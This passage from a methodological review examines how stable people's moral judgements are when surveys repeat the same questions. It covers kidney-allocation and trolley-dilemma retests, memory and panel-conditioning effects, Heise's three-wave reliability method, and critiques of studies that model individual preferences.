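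### A divided public and an undecided person

"Contested" describes how a population's answers divide, whereas "closeness" describes one person's view of a case. In C2, answers split 53% to 47%, and the observed stability was 86.4%. Stability would have been 100% if people never changed their answers, and about 59% if everyone chose A with a probability of 0.53, so the observed figure rules out both explanations of the split.

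The same figure limits how far we can apply the sampling account's assumption that people share a common pool of considerations for each proposition. Koriat and Adiv (2012) found support for this assumption, which would explain why the answers most people give also tend to be the ones each person repeats. But if everybody sampled from exactly the same pool, a 53% to 47% split would mean that each person was choosing almost at random. Most kidney participants were far more consistent than that, so there must have been lasting differences in which considerations they had available or how much weight they gave them.

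People also differed in how often they changed their answers. If every participant had been equally likely to give her usual answer, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 8 points in C2 with twenty answers each, or 11 points with ten. The observed standard deviation was 14.4 points. The 86% average therefore combines some people who hardly ever changed their answers with others who changed them often.

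Suppose, as a simple model, that the differences between people's scores for A and B follow a bell curve centred on zero, so that the public is always evenly divided. The spread of the curve then determines how stable individuals' answers are.

| Standard deviation of score differences | Split in the population | Average pair disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% to 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% to 50% | 41% |
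| 3.5 | 50% to 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 50% to 50% | 4% |

A standard deviation of about 3.5 would match the disagreement observed in C2. With that spread, 22% of people would have a score difference of less than one point and would often change their answers, while 25% would have a difference of more than four points and would almost never change them. This assumes a bell curve, and other distributions could give the same average.

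In the uncontroversial scenarios (U1, U2 and U3), reversals had to be rare because the answers were so lopsided. When 99% of all answers favour one patient, average pair disagreement in a long series cannot exceed 2%. Pair disagreement in the contested scenarios was about 20%, which is more informative because it could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 50%.

A scenario that is easy for most people can also be a hard choice for a particular person. In U2, 99.7% of answers favoured A, but both patients had waited five years, so someone who cared only about time on the waiting list would have no reason to prefer either. The same person would find C1, C2 and C3 easy, because in each of them one patient had waited at least two years longer. A researcher needs to know a person's priorities to predict which of their answers are likely to change, because the split in the population combines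 everyone's answers.

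## Why an answer changes when the question is asked again

The gap between two priority scores helps predict whether someone's answer will change, but it does not explain why it changed. She may have misread a line, never had a settled view, or thought of a good argument in between. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider it crucial whether she had a reason for the change. They argue that someone who reverses a moral judgement for no reason disagrees with herself. She can't resolve the disagreement by trusting the more competent judge, because she made both judgements.

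Two answers cannot separate these explanations, but a third can help, because the explanations make different predictions about it.

| Explanation | What happens to the respondent | Prediction for a third asking |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or inattention | She misreads the case or presses the wrong button | She returns to her usual answer |
| Indifference or indecision | She finds both options equally good, or has no settled view | She may give either answer, whatever she said last time |
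| Memory | She recalls her earlier answer and repeats it | Her answers agree more than her opinion alone would make them |
| Practice | She understands the question or her own view better | She changes her answer less often than before |
| Fatigue | She loses interest in the survey | She answers more erratically, or repeats herself mechanically |
| Reasoned change of mind | She meets or thinks of a convincing argument | She keeps the new answer |

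Unlike the other factors, memory hides changes instead of causing them. A respondent may also change the rule she uses to decide, for example by giving a patient's age less weight, and this change could last even if no argument prompted it.

### A third week of dilemmas

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their 288 respondents to rate the six dilemmas a third time after another six to eight days, and 241 came back in time and passed another attention check. The average correlation between sessions rose from 0.66 for the first and second to 0.74 for the second and third. Dropouts do not explain the rise, because Rehren's thesis reports an increase from 0.67 to 0.74 among the 241 people who completed all three sessions. The correlation rose for every dilemma, most of all for Footbridge (from 0.74 to 0.85). The share of ratings that changed fell from 48% to 43%, and the share that reversed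 from 14% to 12%. The improvement is small, and the confidence intervals of the two average correlations overlap, but it is in the direction we would expect if practice or memory made answers more consistent.

People who had changed their rating of a dilemma between the first two sessions were more likely to change it again by the third. Their odds of a change (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were 3.11 times those of people whose rating had stayed the same. Given how often ratings changed overall, this corresponds to a chance of roughly 57%, compared with 30%. For what Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call revisions, the odds were 4.94 times as high. Revisions seem to be the same as reversals, since both occurred in 14% of ratings, but Rehren's own analysis of reversals gave a ratio of 7.61.

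Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also expected that, if reasons were behind most changes, reflective and open-minded people would change their answers more often. They measured three thinking styles: willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs, enjoyment of demanding thought, and success at problems with a tempting wrong answer. None of the three scores predicted rating changes. Two weakly predicted revisions, with more among people who enjoyed demanding thought and fewer among those who solved more problems. But the scale for enjoyment of thought had low internal consistency (alpha = 0.47), and this noise could have hidden a real relation.

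Participants' own reports offered little more support. About 46% said that they had thought about a scenario outside the survey or discussed it with someone, and 16% said that they had changed their mind as a result. Those who reported changing their mind and did change at least one rating made 17% of the changes in the first interval and 16% in the second. This is almost exactly their share of the sample, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. They made 19% of revisions, only slightly more than their share. The reports don't show which changes had a reason behind them, partly because the questions did not ask about each dilemma separately. People also often misjudge why they changed their minds, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge.

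### What a second change can reveal

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong infer that most changes did not come from reasons, because a change of mind for a good reason should last. The results of the third session suggest that lasting changes were not the main cause, but they cannot show whether participants answered by mistake or were undecided.

Consider a yes-or-no version of the survey in which a respondent approves of the sacrifice with a fixed probability $p$ each time, whatever she answered before. The chance that she reverses from one session to the next is $2p(1-p)$. To reverse twice in three sessions, she has to answer yes-no-yes or no-yes-no, and the chance of that is

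$$p(1-p)p+(1-p)p(1-p)=p(1-p)$$

which is half the chance of reversing once. Half of the people who reverse in the second session will therefore reverse again in the third. This holds for every value of $p$ and for any mixture of people with different values.

Suppose that everybody in one population has a firm opinion but gives the wrong answer by mistake 7.6% of the time. In a second population, 72% of people always give the same answer and 28% toss a coin each time. In both populations, 14% of people reverse their answer from one week to the next, and 50% of those who reversed in the second week reverse again in the third, compared with 8% of the others. Researchers therefore can't tell from the third session whether everyone makes occasional mistakes or a minority is completely undecided.

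A fourth session would help show whether everyone makes occasional slips or a minority answers at random. About 3% of people would split their four answers two and two if everyone made occasional slips, compared with 10.5% if a minority answered at random. The repeated kidney surveys support something closer to an undecided minority, since slips were rare and some participants changed their answers much more often than others.

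The odds ratio is about 11 in both invented populations, well above the 4.94 or 7.61 in the dilemma data. The lower ratios in the dilemma data could partly reflect lasting changes, but the gap does not measure how many there were. A respondent who reverses and then moves to the midpoint has changed again, but this does not count as a second reversal. The statistical models behind the published ratios also allowed some people and some dilemmas to be more changeable than others, which the simple calculation does not.

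Rehren's thesis contains a better guide, because one of its analyses takes the direction of each change into account. A one-point move in one interval went with an average move of 0.39 points in the opposite direction in the other (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.43). If opinions were fixed and every session added an independent error of the same typical size, the figure would be 0.50, because a rating that was too high in the second session would tend to come back down in the third. If all changes were lasting and unrelated to one another, it would be zero. For a mixture, let $V_e$ be the variance of the error in one session and $V_c$ the variance of lasting change in one interval. The expected slope is then

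$$b=-\frac{V_e}{2V_e+V_c}$$

and the lasting share of the variance in rating changes is $1-2|b|$. A slope of −0.39 gives a lasting share of 22%, and the confidence interval runs from 14% to 32%. For the Moral Foundations statements that Hatemi and colleagues repeated over several years, the slope was −0.32 and the lasting share is 36%. A larger share is what we would expect over years, though the unequal intervals make that figure rougher.

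On these assumptions, most of the movement in the dilemma ratings was temporary, but about a fifth could reflect real changes of mind. Rehren points out that his tests could have supported the explanation that people changed their ratings for reasons, but cannot rule it out. People may have had a reason to change their minds after the first session, then changed them back on further reflection.

Passing circumstances could also produce temporary changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, alcohol and a smelly bin next to the computer, and for each they cite studies both for and against an effect on moral judgement. A respondent who was tired only in the second session would return to her earlier answers in the third, as she would after a slip. Unlike a slip, tiredness might push several answers in the same session in the same direction. To test whether circumstances matter, Rehren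 and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest asking participants about them in each session and checking whether they predict the changes.

### Remembered answers

A respondent who remembers her first answer can repeat it without considering the case again. Suppose three in ten respondents do this and the other seven reverse their answers 20% of the time. The survey will then show a reversal rate of only 14%.

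*Respondent and Response Behavior in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig, 2022) reviews research on how well respondents remember their earlier answers. In a study by van Meurs and Saris, about 70% of respondents correctly repeated their answers after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. Later studies that tested recall within a single survey found rates between 60% and 88%. These percentages overstate memory, because people may also repeat an answer correctly by luck or because their opinion has not changed. Van Meurs and Saris therefore asked respondents whether they remembered their answer and compared those who said yes with those who said no. If the first group is right more often, the difference is a rough estimate of the effect of memory.

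Rettig and Bella Struminskaya used the same comparison in the German Internet Panel, whose members answer surveys repeatedly. After four months, some people still remembered their answers, but far fewer than in studies that tested memory within a single survey. Those who did not remember were most often wrong by one point on the scale. Extreme answers were easier to remember than moderate ones, although not every earlier study had found this. If the same is true of moral dilemmas, memory will exaggerate the stability of extreme answers more than that of moderate ones.

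Participants in the dilemma study could probably remember some of their ratings too, but they may not have relied on them. In an experiment that Rettig cites, researchers told some people to use their earlier answers and others to disregard them, and the instruction made almost no difference to test-retest reliability after 17 to 25 days. Current views can also distort memories of earlier ones. When researchers asked people to recall their attitudes from more than ten years before, people remembered them as closer to their current views than they had been.

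After two weeks, the interval that Henry and colleagues favour, respondents may still remember their first answers. Duane Alwin, a specialist in survey measurement, suggested that two years would be enough to avoid this, but few researchers would assume that moral opinions stay fixed for that long.

### When the survey changes the opinion

Asking a question can also make people think about it. According to Jagodzinski, Kühnel and Schmidt (1987), experiments have often found that answers become more reliable when researchers ask the same people the same questions more than once. They report that this "Socratic effect" also occurs in ordinary panel surveys with short intervals. They distinguish two possible causes: the underlying attitudes may become more consistent, or people may only learn to answer more consistently. Both would raise the correlation between later sessions, but only the first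 would mean that people had clarified what they think.

Panel conditioning is any effect of earlier interviews on later answers. Patrick Sturgis and colleagues proposed that a survey prompts people to discuss its subject, follow the news about it or think it over, so that their opinions settle. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024) tested this theory in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, using four waves of a survey on social cohesion in Australia. Across 33 questions, people were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent. Answers to 13 questions also moved slightly towards what others would approve of, contrary to the usual expectation that people become more candid as they get used to a survey. This is a problem for moral surveys because a respondent who increasingly gives the respectable answer may look more stable without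 having a firmer opinion.

People can also become more extreme by repeating their views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often members of a discussion group spoke about an issue and how often they heard others do so. Those who expressed their attitude repeatedly became more extreme, especially when group members used one another's arguments. Choosing a number on a screen is a much weaker form of expression, and the dilemma ratings showed no such trend between the first two sessions.

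*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) shows that judging a single case can change a moral belief. Most people accept the principle that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives", but most also reject killing a healthy patient whose organs would save five others, even though the principle appears to require it. Horne and colleagues expected that people who judged the transplant case would notice this conflict and support the principle less.

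In their first experiment, 195 online workers judged six short stories in the morning. The last story was the transplant case for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Everyone then rated the principle on a slider without numbers, which made the exact answer hard to remember. About six hours later they rated it again, among other statements. Agreement with the principle was lower in the transplant group both immediately ($d$ = 0.79) and in the evening ($d$ = 0.59).

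A second experiment repeated this and added two groups who rated the principle only in the evening. If people had merely tried to appear consistent with a judgement they had just made, these groups should not have differed. They did, though by less than the groups who had also rated the principle in the morning. A randomly chosen member of the control group agreed with the principle more than a randomly chosen member of the transplant group in 67% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. For the groups who had also rated it in the morning, the evening figure was 80%.

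These results have two weaknesses. Only about a third of the participants returned in the evening (67 of 195, and 120 of 373), so the groups may no longer have been comparable, although Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference between the morning ratings of those who returned and those who did not. The follow-up also came only six hours later, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a week. If it does last, a survey that includes the transplant case can change respondents' principles in the first session. Answers to related questions would then agree better between the second and third sessions than between the first and second, because most of the change would already have happened.

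Inviting people to reflect does not always change their answers. In *Socratic Questionnaires*, Hansen, Francis and Greening compared ordinary surveys about philosophical scenarios with conversations in which people could reconsider and revise their first judgement. Across three experiments, they found no consistent difference between the answers. Horne and colleagues confronted people with a specific conflict between two of their own beliefs, which may change answers more than a chance to think again does.

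### Separating error from change with three sessions

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a method for estimating how much of a low retest correlation comes from measurement error and how much from real change. The method compares the correlations between three sessions. Error lowers the correlation between any two sessions by the same amount, however far apart they are, but change lowers it most between the first and third, because people have had longer to change.

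Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the survey, and let $s_{12}$ and $s_{23}$ be the stabilities, meaning the correlations between people's true scores in neighbouring sessions. The three observed correlations are then

$$r_{12}=\rho\,s_{12},\qquad r_{23}=\rho\,s_{23},\qquad r_{13}=\rho\,s_{12}\,s_{23}$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes both stabilities:

$$\rho=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}},\qquad s_{12}=\frac{r_{13}}{r_{23}},\qquad s_{23}=\frac{r_{13}}{r_{12}}$$

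R Documentation's *heise* describes a function that automates this calculation. It takes three waves of data and returns the reliability and the stability between each pair of waves.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report two of the three correlations in their dilemma study, 0.66 and 0.74, but not the one between the first and third sessions. The values in the first column below are therefore invented.

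| Correlation between sessions 1 and 3 (invented) | Reliability | Stability, sessions 1 to 2 | Stability, sessions 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

With a correlation of 0.60, the reliability would be 0.66 × 0.74 / 0.60 = 0.81. The first retest correlation of 0.66 would then be the product of the survey's fairly good reliability (0.81) and the stability of opinions that had changed somewhat within a week (also 0.81). With a correlation of 0.50, the survey would be almost free of error, and nearly all the instability would come from real changes in opinion. A correlation of 0.60 in a sample of 241 people has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.51 to 0.68, so one study of this size could not confidently rule out the values in either of the other rows.

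The method assumes that the survey is equally reliable in every session, that errors in different sessions are unrelated, and that each true score depends on earlier ones only through the score just before it. Repeating moral questions puts all three assumptions in doubt. People remember their earlier answers, so their errors are correlated, most strongly between neighbouring sessions, and the method then overestimates both reliability and real change. The third assumption fails when someone changes her mind and later returns to her original view.

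The Socratic effect violates the first assumption. If nobody's opinion changes but reliability rises from 0.60 in the first session to 0.73 in the second and 0.75 in the third, neighbouring sessions will correlate at 0.66 and 0.74, as in the dilemma study, and the first and third at 0.67. Heise's formulas then give a stability of 0.91 from the first session to the second, when it should be 1, and an impossible 1.01 from the second to the third. The rise in the dilemma correlations could therefore come entirely from people answering more carefully or understanding the questions better.

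Three sessions do not provide enough information to check these assumptions. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) makes this point about studies of personality over twenty years. It adds that some influences on personality may never change, which would make correlations level off instead of falling towards zero. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that estimates from three sessions can vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when stability is low, and that even minor departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly. A fourth session lets researchers test some of the assumptions.

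### Constructed or mismeasured preferences

Even if researchers could perfectly separate error from real change, they would still have to explain what the error is, which political scientists have debated for decades. Philip Converse proposed in the 1960s that many citizens have no real opinion on the policies that surveys ask about, and that their answers vary almost at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that ambiguous questions could produce the same instability, and that opinions looked stable once he had corrected for error. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman sided more with Converse. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) summarise their view as being that people hold conflicting considerations about a policy and sample from them when they answer.

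Psychologists reached a similar idea by studying choices between gambles. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people who chose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win still put a higher price on the second gamble. If people were looking up a stored preference, choosing and pricing should have ranked the gambles the same way. Many psychologists concluded that people construct at least some preferences while answering, and that the task influences the result.

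Asking the same question more often will not settle the dispute. Suppose someone's considerations lead her to choose patient A on 70% of occasions. In classical test theory, her true score is 0.7 and any variation around it is error. If her considerations stay the same from year to year, her true score will be stable, and a statistical correction like Achen's will indicate a stable attitude. Zaller and Feldman would expect the same result. A high corrected correlation therefore shows that something about the person lasts, which could be either a definite preference or a conflict between considerations.

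Changing the question is more informative. If ambiguity causes the instability, clearer wording should reduce it. The kidney comparisons already state each patient's features in plain numbers, yet answers to the contested ones were still unstable, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the main cause there. Confidence ratings would also help, because a person who slips should usually feel sure of her opinion, while someone with conflicting considerations should feel less sure and hesitate, as the kidney participants did when they gave unusual answers to contested scenarios.

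Changing the order or format of questions can also change what people have in mind when they answer. Random error has no consistent direction, so it cannot explain why people judge diverting the trolley more harshly after reading about the man on the footbridge, or why Landy and colleagues found different moral priorities in matching tasks than in choice tasks. These results favour the view that people construct their preferences when asked. Someone who believes in stable preferences can reply that order and format bias the measurement without changing the underlying preference.

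To test whether changing answers are poor measurements of a single preference, researchers would have to find out if people who start from different orders or formats reach the same verdict once they have seen all the material and had time to think. If they do, it would be reasonable to treat that verdict as their preference. If the verdict still depends on the starting point, there may be no single preference to find. People's answers becoming more consistent is not enough to show that they would reach the same verdict from any starting point. The participants in the study by Horne and colleagues could have resolved their conflict either by supporting the principle less or by accepting the transplant, and a different starting point might have led some of them to choose the other option.

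Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong propose an experiment that would fit into an ordinary retest and study how people change their judgements in response to reasons. Between sessions, participants would read arguments against their judgements on some of the dilemmas but not on others. If reasons often change minds, judgements should change more on the dilemmas with arguments. Researchers could then use a third session to check whether those changes last longer than changes that occur without any argument.

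## Whether people change the rule they decide by

A respondent's answer about two patients can change because she applies her rule inconsistently, or because she changes the rule itself, meaning how much weight she gives to the patients' features. More answers will make a model of her rule more accurate if the rule is fixed, but the model will go out of date if the rule keeps changing.

Two invented respondents, Ruth and Dana, choose between a patient who would gain ten more years of life and a patient who has one more child. Each chooses the first patient 80% of the time. Ruth always uses the same weights, but noise in her judgement sometimes leads her to choose the second patient. Dana's judgement has no noise, but she uses one rule throughout each session, with an 80% chance that it puts years of life first and a 20% chance that it puts children first. Each woman has a 32% chance of giving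 different answers in two sessions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

Asking more questions within each session would tell them apart.

| What the researcher compares | Ruth (fixed weights, noisy answers) | Dana (changing weights, no noise) |
|---|---|---|
| One question in two sessions: the answers differ | 32% | 32% |
| One question twice in a session: the answers differ | 32% | 0% |
| Two similar questions in two sessions: both answers change | 10% | 32% |

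One change in Dana's weights alters her answers to all similar questions at once, whereas Ruth's noise affects each answer separately.

Psychologists who study choices between gambles already use repetition within a session for this purpose. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of questions but may change between blocks. If she answers the same question differently within a block, they attribute the difference to error. Let $w$ be the chance that two answers from the same session differ, and $b$ the chance that two answers from different sessions differ. If errors are independent and equally common in every session, the chance that her true preference differs between two sessions is

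$$c=\frac{b-w}{1-2w}$$

With invented rates of 12% within sessions and 20% between them, $c$ is 0.08/0.76, or about 11%. If both rates are 20%, $c$ is zero. On moral questions, the method exaggerates the amount of real change, because people remember their earlier answers best within a session, which lowers $w$. It also counts an undecided person's wavering within a session as error, although she has made no mistake. *Individual true and error model* (2020) notes that accurate analysis of one person requires a large number of answers.

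People's preferences between gambles do seem to drift. In *Testing Transitivity*, 21 of 22 participants reversed their choices more often when the sessions were further apart, and the relation was statistically significant for all but seven. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, explain this pattern with a model in which the weights behind a person's choices tend to persist from one session to the next but occasionally change. Other decision researchers dispute some of the statistical tests behind this work, and the participants were choosing between gambles, not making moral judgements.

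Researchers could apply the same method to kidney allocation, because participants in Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two and in Keswani and colleagues' later study saw each repeated scenario twice per session. However, the response stability measure pools all of a person's answers to a scenario, so it does not separate changes within a session from changes between sessions.

### Comparing models from different sessions

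Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes of rule by fitting a separate model to each session's 60 answers. They used each model to predict which patient would be chosen in every possible comparison (6,561 in Study One and 5,760,000 in Study Two) and counted how often two models' predictions matched. The models were either logistic regressions, which use a weighted sum, or random forests, which combine many decision trees and can capture rules that a weighted sum can't.

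For comparison, the researchers invented a respondent who considers the features in a fixed order, moving to the next only if the patients are equal on the one before. In Study One, this respondent favours the patient with more dependents, then the one who drank less, then the one with fewer crimes, then the one with more life to gain. They applied this rule to the comparisons each real participant had seen. They also compared different people's models with one another. The table shows average agreement.

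| Models compared | Study One, random forests | Study One, logistic regression | Study Two, random forests | Study Two, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 79.9% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| One person's separate sessions | 80.9% | 84.8% | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| The artificial respondent's separate sessions | 88.3% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

The artificial respondent is perfectly consistent, yet the random forests fitted to its sessions disagreed about 12% of the time because each was trained on a different set of only 60 comparisons. The models fitted to real participants' sessions disagreed significantly more often, and Boerstler and colleagues took the gap as evidence that people change their decision-making model from session to session.

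The gap does not prove that people change the rule they decide by, because the artificial respondent makes no errors. If a person follows a fixed rule but gives some noisy answers, the noise will vary between sessions, and the models fitted to those sessions will differ more.

A rough calculation shows how much noise could matter. Suppose that $k$ features vary independently along bell curves, and that a person decides by a fixed weighted sum but gives the opposite answer at random with probability $\eta$. A simple learner weights each feature by how far, on average, the patients she chose exceeded the patients she rejected on it. Two models that learn from separate sets of $n$ answers then agree on approximately this share of new comparisons:

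$$1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{m^2}{m^2+(k-1)/n}\right),\qquad m^2=\frac{2}{\pi}(1-2\eta)^2$$

With five features and 60 answers, agreement is 86% if she makes no errors, 83% if she errs 10% of the time, and 81% if she errs 15% of the time. Noise at these levels lowers agreement by three to five points even if her rule doesn't change. The gaps in the kidney data were 5.5 to 9 points. In randomly generated comparisons, participants' noise probably fell between the Study Two rates for uncontroversial scenarios (at most 1%) and contested ones (12% to 14%), so noise probably explains part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

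The artificial respondent's rule may also be unusually easy to learn. In Study One, where each feature had three equally likely values, the number of dependents alone would settle about two thirds of comparisons. Random forests are made of decision trees, which split on one feature at a time, so they suit a rule that depends mostly on one feature better than one that balances several. In both studies, the gap between real and artificial respondents was smaller with logistic regression than with random forests, as we would expect if this were part of the explanation.

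A better baseline would give each artificial respondent the weights fitted to all of one real participant's sessions, and add as much noise as there is in her answers when she sees the same scenario twice in one session. The researchers could simulate her answers many times, fit a model to each simulated session, and check whether the models fitted to her real sessions differ from each other more than the models fitted to the simulated ones.

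They could also shuffle her answers at random into new sets of 60, each with the usual share of repeated scenarios, and fit models to those sets. If her rule and her level of noise stay the same, it doesn't matter which session an answer came from, so the shuffled sets should agree about as well as the real sessions. If her rule changes between sessions, the real sessions should agree less than the shuffled sets. This test doesn't require them to assume what form her rule takes or to estimate her noise separately.

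Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of different people agreed with one another nearly as well as models of the same person from different sessions. But to compare different people, they fitted each model to all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while to compare a person's sessions, they fitted each model to only 60. More answers make a model more accurate and generally raise its agreement with others, so the comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other. It would be fairer to compare different people using one session from each.

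### A larger study with eight features

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with many more people. They recruited participants through the survey company Qualtrics and asked them to complete five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Each session took about 22 minutes, and consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average.

| Stage | People | Share of those recruited |
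|---|---|---|
| Took part | 1,410 | 100% |
| Remained after the attention checks | 1,227 | 87% |
| Completed at least three sessions | 404 | 29% |
| Completed at least four sessions | 318 | 23% |
| Completed all five sessions | 132 | 9% |

The results cover only the 404 people with at least three valid sessions. As in the smaller kidney studies, those who stayed may have been more stable than most people.

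Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life gained, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. The researchers chose six scenarios to repeat and graded them by how many trade-offs they involved. In U1 and U2, they intended seven features to favour one patient and one to favour the other. In V1 and V2, two features favour each patient and the other four are equal. In W1 and W2, all eight differ, and the researchers intended them to split four to four. In the values they list, however, U2 has two features that favour the less favoured patient, and W2 splits five to three if drinking, crimes and obesity count against a patient.

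On average, participants departed from their usual answer in 6% to 20% of cases, depending on the scenario, and they were most stable on U1 and U2. All eight features differ in those two scenarios but only four differ in V1 and V2, so a larger number of differences cannot explain the instability. This is better evidence on complexity than Boerstler and colleagues had, and it suggests that conflict between the features makes answers unstable.

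To compare a person's sessions, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each one and had the models predict 10,000 random comparisons. Their measure of model stability subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of comparisons on which two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each model picks the left or right patient. If two models agree 80% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, model stability is 0.6.

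Model stability was slightly lower when sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12, *p* < 0.001). The text calls this correlation positive, but the number and the graph's caption both show it is negative. Steady noise alone would not produce this pattern, because it lowers agreement equally at every interval, as in Heise's method. The correlation is therefore better evidence of changing rules than the comparison with the artificial respondent.

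This is still weak evidence, because the time between sessions accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in the ranks. The *p*-value may also be too small, because one person with five sessions supplies ten pairs of models, and those pairs are not independent. Many of the longest intervals must come from people who completed more sessions or took longer breaks, and such people may differ from the rest in other ways. Comparing neighbouring and distant sessions within each person would remove this last problem.

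### Model entropy

A person might also change her rule by relying on more or fewer features. Keswani and colleagues measured this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a model's predictions among the features that contribute to them. If $q_j$ is feature $j$'s share of the total importance, model entropy is

$$H=-\sum_j q_j\ln q_j$$

Entropy is zero when one feature decides everything and 2.08 when all eight matter equally. Two equally important features give 0.69, and four give 1.39. In a regression that also included the closeness of the scenario and response time, each additional unit of entropy was associated with response stability 11.7 points lower. By that estimate, a person whose model relied equally on four features would be about 8 points less stable than one whose model relied equally on two.

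But noise can raise entropy too. If a respondent tossed a coin for every answer, a model fitted to her 60 answers would still give each feature a small accidental weight. If those weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, and the features varied equally, entropy would average about 1.8, the same as if six features mattered equally. High entropy may therefore mean either that someone weighs many considerations or that her answers contain little information about any of them.

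### Four groups of respondents

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants into four groups at the medians of two measures: average response stability and cumulative model stability, which adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions.

| Answers | Session models | People | Model entropy over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Starts low and falls (*r* = −0.23) |
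| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Starts higher and falls (*r* = −0.19) |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Stays fairly high (*r* = −0.08, not significant) |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Highest of the four, and stays high |

They suggest that the groups change their preferences in different ways. People with stable answers come to rely more on their most important feature. People with unstable answers but stable models keep using many features and change their rule very little. People who are unstable on both measures either substantially change the importance they give to each feature or answer more randomly.

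A median split puts half the sample on each side however stable people are overall, so "unstable" means only less stable than the typical participant. The four groups could easily be sections of one continuous spread rather than four kinds of people. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.65. If both followed bell curves with that correlation, splitting them at their medians would put about 108 people in the two mixed groups, and the actual number was 104. Many people in those groups may be there because a small error in one measure moved them across a median.

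Because model stability is added up over consecutive pairs of sessions, it also depends on how many sessions a person completed. Five sessions give four pairs, and three sessions give only two. Someone with five sessions whose models agree at only 0.5 in each pair scores 2.0, while someone with three sessions whose models agree at 0.8 scores 1.6. Keswani and colleagues do not mention a correction for this. Without one, people who completed fewer sessions would be more likely to count as unstable even if their models agreed well. Averaging over the pairs would avoid the problem.

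The evidence that the least stable group keeps changing its weights is also weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report that model shift in this group rose strongly over the sessions (*r* = 0.74). Model shift is the running sum of squared distances between the feature importances in consecutive sessions, so it grows even for someone whose rule is fixed, because the fitted importances vary a little each time. The distance between each session's importances and the first session's would be more informative, because it would increase if the weights were drifting but stay about the same if the differences came only from steady noise.

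### How well the models predicted later answers

The division into groups is more useful for showing whose answers are hard to predict. For each participant, Keswani and colleagues trained two neural networks on 80% of the participant's answers and tested them on the rest. One network computes a priority score for each patient, as a Bradley-Terry model does, but the score need not be a weighted sum. The other predicts the choice directly. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers pooled together.

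On average, the Bradley-Terry network made 16 more wrong predictions per hundred for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The other individual network gave similar results. With GPT-2 the difference was only 5 per hundred, but its error rate was higher than those of the individual networks in all four groups.

GPT-2 also made slightly more errors on the most stable group than on the two mixed groups (a difference of 0.03). Keswani and colleagues attribute this to its training on the whole population. A model of what most people choose has trouble predicting a person who consistently follows an unusual rule, even though a model fitted to that person alone can predict her choices easily.

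Instability was bound to be related to error, because even a model with exactly the right weights will get some answers wrong if a respondent answers the same question differently. The least stable group may also have supplied less training data, if people with fewer sessions were more likely to end up in it. Three sessions leave 144 answers for training and five leave 240. The difference of 0.16 therefore does not measure how much people's rules had changed.

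To see whether models go out of date, the researchers trained the networks on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, the Bradley-Terry network's error rose significantly with the number of questions since training when it was trained on the first, third or fourth session. The result for the second session was just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). Assuming natural logarithms, their regression for models trained on the first session implies the following error rates.

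| Group | 10 questions after training | 240 questions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stable on both measures | 15% | 17% |
| Unstable on both measures | 27% | 31% |

Error rose by about four points in the least stable group, much less than the 12-point difference between the groups at the start, so gradual drift explains only a small part of why those people were hard to predict. But Dana's kind of change would not make error rise over time. If someone's weights change at random in each session, a model of one session will predict the next poorly, but it will do no worse in the sessions after that.

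The rise in error may also be less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the regression treats 28,219 error rates from about 400 people as independent observations. Another possible explanation for the rise is that people answered more carelessly in later sessions. Researchers could test this by training a model on the last session and predicting answers from earlier ones. If rules drift, error should increase the further back the model predicts, whereas if people became more careless, the earlier answers should be easier to predict.

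Keswani and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026, with the same main figures. The data are public, so other researchers could run most of these checks without a new survey.

### Fatigue or a settled view

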